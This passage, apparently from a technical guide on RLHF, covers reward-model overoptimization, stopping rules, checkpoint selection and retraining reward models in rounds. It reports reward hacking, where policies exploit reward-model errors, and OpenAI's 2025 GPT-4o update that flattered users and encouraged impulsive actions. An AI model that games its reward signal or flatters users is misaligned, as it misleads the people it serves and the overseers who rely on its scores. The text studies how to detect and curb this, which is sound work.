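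The choice of judge also affected the results. Overoptimization appeared limited when the judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. With a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on that data, the win rate fell as KL grew in more cases. Meta also used outside judges, since its reward models might favor its own chat models. Those chat models had a lower win rate against ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's reward models, though the latest version's win rate was still above 60%. Meta also monitored a more general reward model trained on a range of public datasets and saw no divergence.

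### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

Human evaluations can also contain the same error as the training signal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning favored the new signal because it was the easiest to increase.

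Before the launch, the new model's scores on OpenAI's evaluation datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

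OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used and shows no reward or KL curves, so we can't match the case to a particular point in a PPO run. The case is relevant to the human gap because both the thumbs ratings and the A/B tests recorded how users felt about a response soon after reading it. If people tend to enjoy agreement at that moment, flattery will score well on both measures, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

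The remedy is to collect a different kind of human judgment. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts who spend time with a model, and let users opt in to early testing to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good. A similar check for an RLHF run would give raters time to verify facts and include prompts where the most pleasing response is a bad one, such as a request to praise a flawed plan.

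## How practitioners decide when to stop

Neither the reward curve nor the KL curve shows when true quality peaks, so practitioners need another way to decide when to stop. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert regards overoptimization as unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. But deciding when to stop is separate from choosing which checkpoint to use. If practitioners save checkpoints regularly, training too long wastes compute, but they can still use the better policy from earlier in the run.

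### A fixed number of steps

The simplest rule is to train for a number of steps that worked before. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI trained policies of all three sizes on 256,000 responses, or 500 steps. It found no benefit from longer training with its 1.3-billion-parameter policy. When it doubled the length, with three random seeds, scores on two reading comprehension benchmarks started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even though pretraining text was mixed in to prevent such losses. OpenAI left open whether larger policies or more prompts would justify longer runs.

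Singhal and colleagues set the number of steps separately for each dataset, depending on how quickly training converged and whether KL needed time to fall. A run of 200 steps took them about 32 GPU-hours, so checking whether 400 steps would help would take about 64. Once the number of steps is set, stopping there takes no extra compute.

The step count stops being valid when the setup changes. For example, if someone doubles the learning rate in a run without a KL penalty, the policy may reach its best point in about half as many steps. Training for the old number of steps would then take it far past that point.

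Some projects limit how long they train on the learned reward instead of limiting the whole run. The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained with GRPO. The model's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, so a few hundred steps may be enough for a large gain on chat benchmarks. The score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but that gain is harder to interpret because DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the judgments that trained its helpfulness reward model.

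*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, puts RLHF after all its other training stages for the same reason. Running RLHF last shortens the time during which the policy is trained on a reward it can exploit.

### A KL budget

A team using a KL budget stops the run when KL from the reference reaches a set value. To choose that value, the team can train one run well past the expected peak, have people or an independent judge compare its checkpoints, and use the KL of the best one as the limit for later runs. The trainer already logs KL, so most of the extra work is the first long run and its evaluation.

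A KL budget transfers better than a step count to a new learning rate, because a faster run reaches the budget sooner. But it doesn't transfer well to a new reward model. Larger reward models allowed more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a budget carried over from a smaller one would stop the run too early. The budget also needs adjusting if responses have become longer, and a run with a strong KL penalty may level off before reaching it.

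Thresholds copied from other people's code are particularly risky. The example code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, prints a warning when KL exceeds 0.5. It applies this limit to four metrics with different names, including TRL's total KL per response and its KL between successive policies. A limit of 0.5 nats per response would trigger a warning near the start of most of the runs described so far, while the same limit on KL between successive policies would allow very large updates.

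His other rules of thumb include investigating a run when the clip fraction exceeds 30% or the mean response length changes by more than 30%. These are reasonable grounds for checking a run, but he presents no tests of how well they detect overoptimization. The length rule would have flagged two of Singhal and colleagues' three standard PPO runs, although both policies beat the SFT model in simulated comparisons.

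### A threshold on reward gained per nat

Another rule is to stop training when the policy gains too little reward per additional nat of KL. PPO with a KL penalty already applies a version of this rule, since at convergence the marginal reward per nat equals the penalty coefficient λ. Applying the rule by hand is useful mainly when λ is very small or zero.

In the invented log used earlier, the policy gained 0.050 points per nat between 16 and 36 nats, and 0.007 per nat between 36 and 64. With a threshold of 0.02, the team would end the run at 64 nats and go back to the checkpoint at 36. The calculation needs no extra evaluation, but the checkpoints have to be far enough apart. If each mean score has a standard error of 0.05, the gain per nat between checkpoints 2 nats apart has a standard error of 0.035, which is larger than the threshold.

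The threshold for reward gain per nat of KL has no natural value, because it depends on the reward model's units and the gain also falls in healthy runs. More importantly, the rule can miss an exploit that keeps raising the reward model's score, as can the ratio of √KL to reward.

### Early stopping on a held-out evaluation

Early stopping means evaluating the policy at intervals on held-out prompts and ending the run when the results stop improving. Most versions wait through a set number of evaluations without improvement, called the patience, before stopping. In *Llama 2*, Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to stop its PPO runs after 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours.

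How well validation scores protect against overoptimization depends on what produces them. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluated PPO checkpoints on validation sets every 200 steps and kept the one with the best reward score to guard against overoptimization. But if the score comes from the same reward model that trains the policy, this method mainly guards against overfitting to the training prompts, and it may even select the most overoptimized checkpoint. *Rufus-Air* tracked a reward model score every five steps on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a different dataset from the one used for training. This is a stricter test of how the policy handles new prompts, but it doesn't remove errors in the reward model.

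A held-out reward model or an independent judge can detect some of those errors. A detector of unusual responses is another option. Miao and colleagues used the share of outliers in their reward model's internal representation to decide when to stop PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On two test sets, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy much better than one trained with ordinary PPO, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. They attribute the second result to the penalty restricting the policy throughout training, while early stopping lets it move freely until the detector finds a problem. Human comparisons would make this evidence stronger.

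### EvalStop and its simulated runs

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a patience rule for GPU clusters shared by many teams. When a run's evaluation score falls below the previous one twice in a row, their scheduler ends the run, frees the GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator, with 200 training jobs in each of five trials. In the main experiment, 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of those runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the other 40%, which they call healthy, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The scheduler received a new score after every 15% of a run.

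The table compares EvalStop with two other stopping rules. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped. The false alarm rate is the share of runs that were not overoptimizing but that the rule stopped anyway.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
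| Plateau in the training loss | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss-plateau rule has almost exactly the same precision as stopping every RLHF run, so its alarms don't help identify which runs are overoptimizing. The rule in the last row stops every healthy RLHF run, but its false alarm rate is 64.5% rather than 100%. This implies that the calculation also includes other kinds of fine-tuning job, which never overoptimize in the simulator. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the false alarm rate would be about 2% for EvalStop and 38% for the loss-plateau rule.

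The loss-plateau rule fails in the simulator because Zhang and colleagues built it so that the loss flattens at similar points in both kinds of run. That assumption is plausible, because PPO's loss is a poor measure of progress, but the experiment doesn't test it.

EvalStop became less accurate as they added more noise to the evaluation scores.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
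|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The simulated runs fell between 0.10 and 0.30 below their peak, so the decline was easy to see at low noise. A more gradual decline in a real run would be harder to detect.

More frequent evaluation saved more compute. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at the default interval and less than 1% at intervals of 30%. The right patience also depends on the interval. At the default interval, a rule requiring four consecutive falls in score stopped only two runs, because most runs ended before four evaluations could follow the peak.

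These results all come from simulated curves, and Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is replaying the rule on real training logs. Their healthy runs also keep improving, so the experiment includes no saturated run, in which quality is flat and noise alone determines whether the score rises or falls.

### What noise does to a patience rule

Noise alone can trigger the rule even when true quality stays constant. If the noise is independent between evaluations, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders. One of these is steadily falling, so the chance of two consecutive falls is one in six. The chance is higher over a longer run.

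| Evaluations during a flat run | Chance of two consecutive falls | Chance of three consecutive falls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | – |
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

EvalStop would therefore stop about half of all saturated runs within six evaluations. Stopping a saturated run does little harm, because its true quality has already levelled off and the saved checkpoint should be about as good as any later one. It also saves compute, so counting these stops as false alarms would make the rule look much worse than it is. The main risk is that the run was only stalled, or would have improved again with more time. Saving the optimizer state and the value model along with the policy makes it possible to resume training if the tests in the previous section support doing so.

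Stopping a run that is still improving costs more. The size of that risk depends on how much the policy improves between evaluations, compared with the noise. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The next table shows the chance that three successive win rates fall in order if the true win rate changes by a constant amount each time, with normally distributed noise.

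| True change between evaluations | Chance of two consecutive falls |
|---|---|
| +2.2 points | 2% |
| +1.1 points | 6% |
| 0 | 17% |
| −1.1 points | 34% |
| −2.2 points | 54% |

Even when the true win rate drops by 2.2 points between evaluations, noise often interrupts the sequence of falling scores. A rule that counts evaluations since the last best score avoids this problem, because a lucky evaluation resets the count only if it beats every earlier score. This rule also stops flat runs sooner. After six evaluations of a flat run, there is a 75% chance that neither of the next two sets a new best.

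Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues paid about $3.50 to have OpenAI models judge 100 outputs. At that price, 500 comparisons cost $17.50 per checkpoint and 2,000 cost $70. Going from 500 to 2,000 reduces the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.1, but doesn't remove judge biases that affect every checkpoint.

### Re-testing the best checkpoint

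Choosing the checkpoint with the highest noisy score favors checkpoints that scored well by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55%, and a judge scores each on 500 separate prompts. The highest measured win rate will average about 58.4%, which is 3.4 points too high. With 20 checkpoints, the average overestimate rises to 4.2 points.

Retesting the winning checkpoint on prompts that played no part in the choice removes this bias. Rerunning the judge on the same prompts isn't enough, because some of the luck comes from which prompts were in the set. If the checkpoint scores 55% on the new prompts, the original 58.4% was an overestimate, and the drop doesn't mean the policy has become worse.

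Chance also affects which checkpoint scores best, but choosing the wrong one may not matter much because the gold-score curve is flat near its peak. A checkpoint far past the peak is more worrying, especially if it comes after the warning signs appeared.

### Human comparison of saved checkpoints

Human evaluation is the most direct evidence of true quality, but also the most expensive, so it makes sense to narrow down the candidates with a cheaper evaluation first. In *Llama 2*, Meta compared candidate models using its latest reward models, then checked major versions with human evaluations. The main human evaluation of helpfulness used about 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt.

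Meta measured agreement between the raters with Gwet's AC2, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement varied between 0.37 and 0.55, and was lower when the two models had similar win rates. Neighboring checkpoints from one run are usually very similar, so comparing them is likely to produce noisy labels. A small budget is better spent comparing a few widely spaced checkpoints.

Comparing two checkpoints directly also takes about a quarter as many labels as comparing each with the SFT model, for the same precision. If 1,000 labels are split between two comparisons with the SFT model, the difference between the win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If raters use all 1,000 labels to compare the checkpoints with each other, the standard error is 1.6 points.

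*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI used human ratings to choose between runs with different learning rates, and that the final InstructGPT models were the checkpoints labelers rated highest on a seven-point scale. To choose among SFT models, OpenAI used the reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The score is more trustworthy for SFT models than for PPO models because SFT models haven't been optimized against it.

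Teams that collect preferences regularly can also compare checkpoints with little extra work. Meta sampled responses from both its new model and the previous one during the next round of annotation, so the labels it needed for reward model training also showed which model people preferred.

### Published practice

The table summarizes the stopping rules in published projects. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, and the other runs with a named algorithm used PPO.

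| Work | Length of training on the learned reward | How it chose the stopping point or checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 500 steps of 512 responses | Fixed length, then human ratings to choose between learning rates |
| *Llama 2* | 200 to 400 steps of 512 responses | Early stopping with evaluations on held-out prompts |
| Singhal and colleagues | 150 to 200 steps of 64 responses | Number of steps set for each dataset |
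| *DeepSeek-R1* (GRPO) | Last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage | Limited exposure to preference rewards because of reward hacking |
| *Probing Preference Representations* | Batches of 64 responses, with an evaluation every 200 steps | Best reward score on validation data |
| *Rufus-Air* (algorithm not specified here) | Released iteration 29 | Tracked a reward model score on held-out prompts every five steps |

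These step counts can't be compared directly because the batch sizes differ. Meta also started PPO from a policy it had already fine-tuned on the highest-scoring of many sampled responses, so its runs began closer to the limits of the reward model than a run from an SFT model would.

Most of these projects either trained for a fixed length or used an evaluation on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. None used a KL budget or a threshold on reward per nat as its main rule. The projects differ in whether anyone outside the training loop judged the result.

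### Making the stopping point matter less

A KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so the exact stopping step matters less, but practitioners still have to choose the penalty's coefficient. In OpenAI's human ratings of InstructGPT, coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

Too strong a penalty keeps the run stable but produces a worse policy. When Singhal and colleagues tripled λ from 0.04 to 0.12, the policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with standard PPO on their three datasets. A penalty also doesn't prevent every kind of damage. OpenAI couldn't eliminate the drops in its 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores even with λ = 2, but mixing in enough pretraining text eliminated them.

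Capping the reward works differently, by reducing the incentive to chase extreme scores. The simplest cap treats every score above a chosen limit as equal to that limit. A smoother alternative is

r_new = log(1 / (1 + exp(r₀ − r)))

where r is the original score and r₀ is a target. If r₀ = 0, raising the score from −1 to 0 adds 0.62 to the new reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. PPO therefore concentrates on improving poor responses instead of making high-scoring ones score even higher.

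Capping the reward helps only if the score is reasonably accurate below the cap. If the reward model gives a bad response a score just under the cap, PPO still learns to produce it. A low cap can also slow learning by giving good responses nearly equal rewards even when they differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping normalized rewards delayed instability without removing its cause, so a capped run still needs an independent evaluation.

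Rescaling rewards is different from capping them, though people sometimes confuse the two. Singhal and colleagues subtracted a moving average from the rewards and divided by a moving standard deviation. Responses became shorter than under standard PPO on all three datasets, but the policy won 49%, 46% and 41% of comparisons with standard PPO. The 49% wasn't significantly different from 50%.

Checkpoint averaging makes the final model less dependent on the last few updates. The InstructGPT trainer kept an exponential moving average of the policy's weights with a decay rate of 0.992:

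w_avg ← 0.992·w_avg + 0.008·w_current

Older weights gradually lose influence, and the most recent 86 updates to the average account for about half of it. If the policy keeps moving in one direction, the average lags about 125 updates behind it. That lag is 3% of the InstructGPT run if the trainer updated the average after each of the 4,000 gradient updates, but a quarter if it did so once per step.

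Averaging checkpoints can cancel some of the random movement between them, but it only delays a steady move towards an exploit. Averaging is an established practice, though it has less direct evidence behind it than human ratings or a tuned KL penalty. OpenAI's reported tests of the learning rate, batch size and λ don't isolate its effect. An averaged model is also a new policy, so it needs its own evaluation.

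### A procedure for a small team

A small team can combine these methods without paying for human evaluation throughout the run. Some of the steps below have experimental or mathematical support, while others are only sensible habits.

1. Set aside two groups of unseen prompts, one for monitoring and one for the final test. Include each important kind of prompt in both. The need for a separate final test follows from the bias in choosing the best of several noisy scores.
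2. Choose a judge that doesn't share the training reward model's preference data. Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues support this, since overoptimization looked smaller when the judge had learned from the same data.
3. Start with a moderate KL penalty and try at least one weaker and one stronger value. OpenAI's human ratings show that λ matters, but its best values apply to its own reward scale. Trying three values is custom.
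4. Plan for about ten evaluations, and save the policy, value model and optimizer state at each one. The number is custom. The simulated EvalStop runs support frequent evaluation, though they can't give the best interval for a real run.
5. At each evaluation, compare about 500 responses with the SFT model's responses to the same prompts, and read some of the highest-scoring ones. The calculations above give the noise for 500 comparisons. Reading responses is custom, but it can reveal exploits that an automated judge also rewards.
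6. Pause the run after three evaluations without a new best result, or sooner if the responses show an obvious exploit. Waiting for three is custom. If the score is flat, run the tests for stalled optimization before ending the run for good.
7. Choose two or three well-separated checkpoints, including one from before any warning signs, and have people compare them directly on the final test prompts. Human judgments are the best available evidence here, though a few hundred comparisons can't separate nearly equal policies.
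8. If the results are too close to call, use the checkpoint with the lower KL. This is custom, but it is consistent with the flat peak of the gold-score curve. If the latest checkpoint clearly wins and quality was still rising, resume training from it and set aside new prompts for the next final test.

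## What changes when the reward model is retrained in rounds

Once a PPO run has reached its useful limit, more steps mostly exploit the reward model's errors. Teams therefore often collect new preferences, train a new reward model and run PPO again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that production RLHF is rarely a single pass and that teams also update their evaluation prompts and safety policies along the way.

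In a new round, the latest policy writes pairs of responses, people choose between them, and the new reward model learns from their choices, so its training data includes examples of the text it will have to score. Suppose the policy has learned to end half of its answers with a needless apology. Raters will tend to prefer the answers without one, so the new reward model learns to score apologies lower. This only works while the policy still writes both kinds of answer. If every answer ends with an apology, both responses in each pair have one, and the reward model can't learn from these comparisons to score apologies lower.

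Anthropic began retraining in rounds because its reward models became less reliable at high scores. On comparisons where both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives three explanations: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two responses above a high threshold usually have similar scores. New data from a better policy mainly helps with the shortage of good examples, so accuracy on high-scoring pairs will probably stay lower than on ordinary ones.

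A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can hide this problem. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that the reward has to distinguish between the current policy's responses, especially those to the same prompt.

### How the curves restart

Each new reward model has its own zero point and unit, so its scores don't continue the previous model's reward curve. Even after a team aligns the zero points and units, two reward models can score the same policy differently.

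| Policy | Score from the first reward model | Score from the second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0 |
| Policy after round one | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Policy after round two | 3.1 | 2.5 |

If round two continues from the first round's policy, the logged score drops from 4.0 to 1.5 at the boundary, although the policy hasn't changed. The drop suggests that the new reward model no longer rewards some of the old exploits. The score then climbs only to 2.5, so plotting the two rounds end to end would make the second policy look worse than the first. Scoring saved checkpoints from every round with the newest reward model avoids this mistake. However, that model probably scores the policy trained against it too high, so the comparison still needs an independent judge.

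The KL curve restarts at zero or continues from its earlier value, depending on which policy the round starts from and which reference model it uses. A policy that restarts from the SFT model also has to repeat its early progress.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. It trained a new policy in every round instead of continuing with the old one. Each new reward model learned from the old and new comparisons together. The responses in Anthropic's data came from three sources of increasing quality:

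| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

All three accuracies are for the same final reward model, so they don't show reward models getting worse from round to round. That model also gave the later responses higher scores, but this is weaker evidence of progress because Anthropic had trained the policies to score well with earlier versions of it.

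People strongly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on the older data, but it also had a dataset about 20% larger, better training settings, and a reward model that could process longer conversations. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained only for helpfulness. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model. The other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources, so the totals were almost equal. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

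This result supports collecting comparisons from better policies even when the number of labels is fixed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixed data came from best-of-n sampling, which requires no RLHF. The two runs also drew some of their prompts from different comparisons. Anthropic thinks its crowdworkers probably improved as the project went on, so the later labels may also have been better.

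RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected comparisons from several checkpoints and rounds at once. This makes the data more varied and makes it less likely that both responses in a pair exploit the same flaw in the reward model.

The rounds didn't eliminate the gap between predicted and actual human preferences. The crowdworkers' Elo ratings described earlier, which rose less than the reward model predicted, came from these final models. The weekly rounds also added no harmlessness comparisons, so they provided no new data about the reward model's errors on sensitive prompts.

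### Successive versions of Llama 2

Meta also worked in rounds, producing five versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. As new batches of preferences arrived, it trained better reward models and collected more prompts. *Llama 2* describes how Meta used both PPO and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of many sampled responses. Meta sampled these responses only from its 70-billion-parameter model, and trained the smaller models on the selected ones.

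The five versions therefore differ in more than their reward models. The case shows that Meta found repeated data collection worthwhile, but not how much of the improvement came from new reward models rather than more prompts or a different algorithm.

### What the scaling law predicts

Gao and colleagues used their law for a single run to predict the benefit of rounds. As before, d is the square root of KL from the starting policy, and α and β are the fitted constants. Suppose k rounds together cover the distance d. Each round then covers d/k and adds

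(d/k)·(α − β·ln(d/k))

to the gold score. Multiplying by k gives the total:

R = d·(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

The first two terms are the gain from a single run over the same distance, so splitting the run into k rounds adds β·d·ln k. With β = 0.3 and d = 10, using four rounds adds about 4.2 points, and each doubling of k adds about 2.1. The table also assumes α = 1.

| Rounds | Distance per round | KL within each round (nats) | Predicted total gain |
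|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 9.3 |

Each extra round helps less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds 2.1 points, while going from three to four adds 0.9. But the formula has no upper limit, so it can't be right for arbitrarily many rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to hold only up to some maximum k, because their law fails at very short distances.

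The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. This could make it too pessimistic, because pooled data may produce a better reward model with a smaller β. It could also make it too optimistic, because the policy may already have made the easiest improvements, so later rounds may not have the same quick early gains. The prediction also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which requires every round to continue from the previous policy and keep moving in much the same direction.

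Splitting the run into rounds also can't recover everything lost to reward model errors. In the formula, it offsets only the loss that β describes, not any reduction in α caused by noise in the reward model.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human raters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. Every round involved the following steps:

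1. The previous round's policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose the better one in each pair. The SFT model wrote the responses for the first round.
2. A new proxy reward model learned from these comparisons, in some experiments together with those from earlier rounds.
3. PPO trained a policy for 6,000 steps with λ = 0.0001.

They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps.

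The results were best when each reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far and each policy restarted from the SFT model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the gold score at a given KL rose. The first-round collapse beyond about 200 nats was gone by the fourth round under every way of combining the data. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

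The average scores did not reflect all of that overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also standardized the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions. In all four rounds, the distributions grew apart again at high KL, even when the averages were close.

Pooling all the comparisons gave higher gold scores than using only the latest 1,000, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Drawing 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds did slightly better than using only the latest, but worse than pooling. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, so much of its advantage probably came from its size. New data still helped when the amount stayed the same. In the fourth round, a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which also had 1,000. This agrees with Anthropic's controlled comparison, although this setup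 had only four seeds.

Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models' scores or weights was no better overall than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during PPO, whereas pooling only makes reward model training longer.

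A larger project, such as one that starts with 50,000 comparisons, may gain much less from its second round. The first round here had only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed to clearly beat chance in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the initial reward model may have been unusually easy to exploit.

The study doesn't directly test the formula for k rounds, because the formula splits a fixed distance into shorter pieces. The study's rounds were all the same length, so four of them involved four times as much training as one. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that α and β stay constant. If they had, every run that restarted from the SFT model would have followed the same gold-score curve. The curves improved instead, so at least part of the benefit came from better reward models.

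### Where each round should start

The starting policy matters because an overoptimized policy can carry its bad habits into the next round. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points: the SFT model, the previous round's final policy, and a mixture of two earlier policies' weights. They computed the mixture as

start of this round = (1 − η)·(start of last round) + η·(end of last round)

With η = 0.5, the second round would start halfway between the SFT model and the first trained policy. The third would start from weights that are 25% SFT model, 25% first policy and 50% second policy.

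| Starting point | KL from the SFT model at the start | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Zero | Most robust, with no overoptimized policy to repair |
| Mixture of weights | High | Improved steadily on average, but didn't rescue badly overoptimized seeds |
| Previous policy | High | Overoptimized again in round two and didn't recover |

When each round started from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that combined data in the same way but restarted from the SFT model improved in every round, so the reward models were good enough to train better policies. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's low entropy after so much training, since even a better reward model can't reinforce good responses that the policy no longer produces.

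Restarting from the SFT model takes more PPO steps because it discards useful changes along with harmful ones. Wolf and colleagues also warn that it limits how far optimization can go. Continuing from the previous round's policy may still work if that round stopped early enough. They trained their policies for 6,000 steps in every round, even after the gold score had collapsed, which is a harsh test of continuing. A sensible compromise is to continue from a checkpoint saved before quality declined and run a short comparison with a restart from the SFT model.

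Mixing weights worked better with larger reward models, probably because the intermediate policies were less overoptimized. With more rounds, mixing might match restarting, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test this.

### Reward models that change during a run

Some newer methods update the reward model during policy training instead of between rounds. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as preference labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They also used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and chose especially informative comparisons, so the tenfold reduction in labels doesn't come from frequent updates alone. By extrapolation, they predict a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

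Reward curves are harder to interpret when the reward model keeps changing. In *Cooper* (2025), a study on math problems, the training reward with a frozen reward model jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on a separate test fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5, yet accuracy rose to 58.05%. The reward can therefore stay flat while the policy improves, if the reward model becomes stricter at the same time. Rewards from a rule-based checker also produced steady progress, so the experiment doesn't show that a changing reward model is necessary when answers are easy to check.

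The reward model can be updated without new human judgments. In the adaptive method from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scores several responses to each prompt, then trains on the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Only a small part of the reward model changes, so the updates take little compute. With RLOO, the method raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. But a simpler version, which updated only the reward model's output layer and didn't use the policy's internal activations, lowered the win rate to 66.9%.

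Such methods are risky because the reward model labels its own training data. If it already gives an exploit the highest score, it will label the exploit as the better response, and training on that label may strengthen the mistake. New human comparisons can correct it. The full method did improve accuracy on a separate set of preferences, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, so the policy's activations can add useful information. Even so, the method is better suited to slowing the reward model's decline within a run than to replacing a new round of human labels.

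### More steps, another round, or neither

A new round costs much more than a few hundred extra training steps. Anthropic's weekly rounds each added about 4,400 comparisons on average. Before paying for that many, a team can run the fresh-label test described earlier on about 500 pairs from the current policy. If the team goes ahead, it can use those labels as the new round's first training data, but it can no longer use them as a test.

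Suppose the reward model correctly predicts 58% of raters' choices between two responses. If two raters agree on 75% of the pairs, a new reward model has plenty to learn. If they agree on only 60%, the responses may be too similar for more comparisons of the same kind to help.

Together with the quality measurements and the best-of-n test described earlier, this gives a reasonable basis for the decision:

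| Evidence on unseen prompts | Next move |
|---|---|
| Human or independent ratings are still rising | Train for more steps |
| Ratings are flat, but the reward model can still pick out clearly better responses | Fix the training setup, then train for more steps |
| Ratings are flat or falling, and the reward model predicts choices much worse than people agree | Collect a new round of preferences |
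| Ratings are flat, the reward model predicts choices well, and best-of-n finds little improvement | Stop |

After each round, the team should compare its best policy directly with the previous round's best. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 60% is clear progress, while 52% could be chance. In simulated experiments, performance plateaued after three rounds, which is a reason to expect smaller gains from later rounds. But those experiments used tiny models and only 1,000 new comparisons per round, so they don't establish a general rule for when to stop.

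If progress stops while users still complain about the same fault, the labels may be wrong. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, because they weren't expected to check facts thoroughly. More labels from the same process would train the next reward model to score broken links highly too. The raters would need different instructions or more time to check answers before another round is worth paying for.
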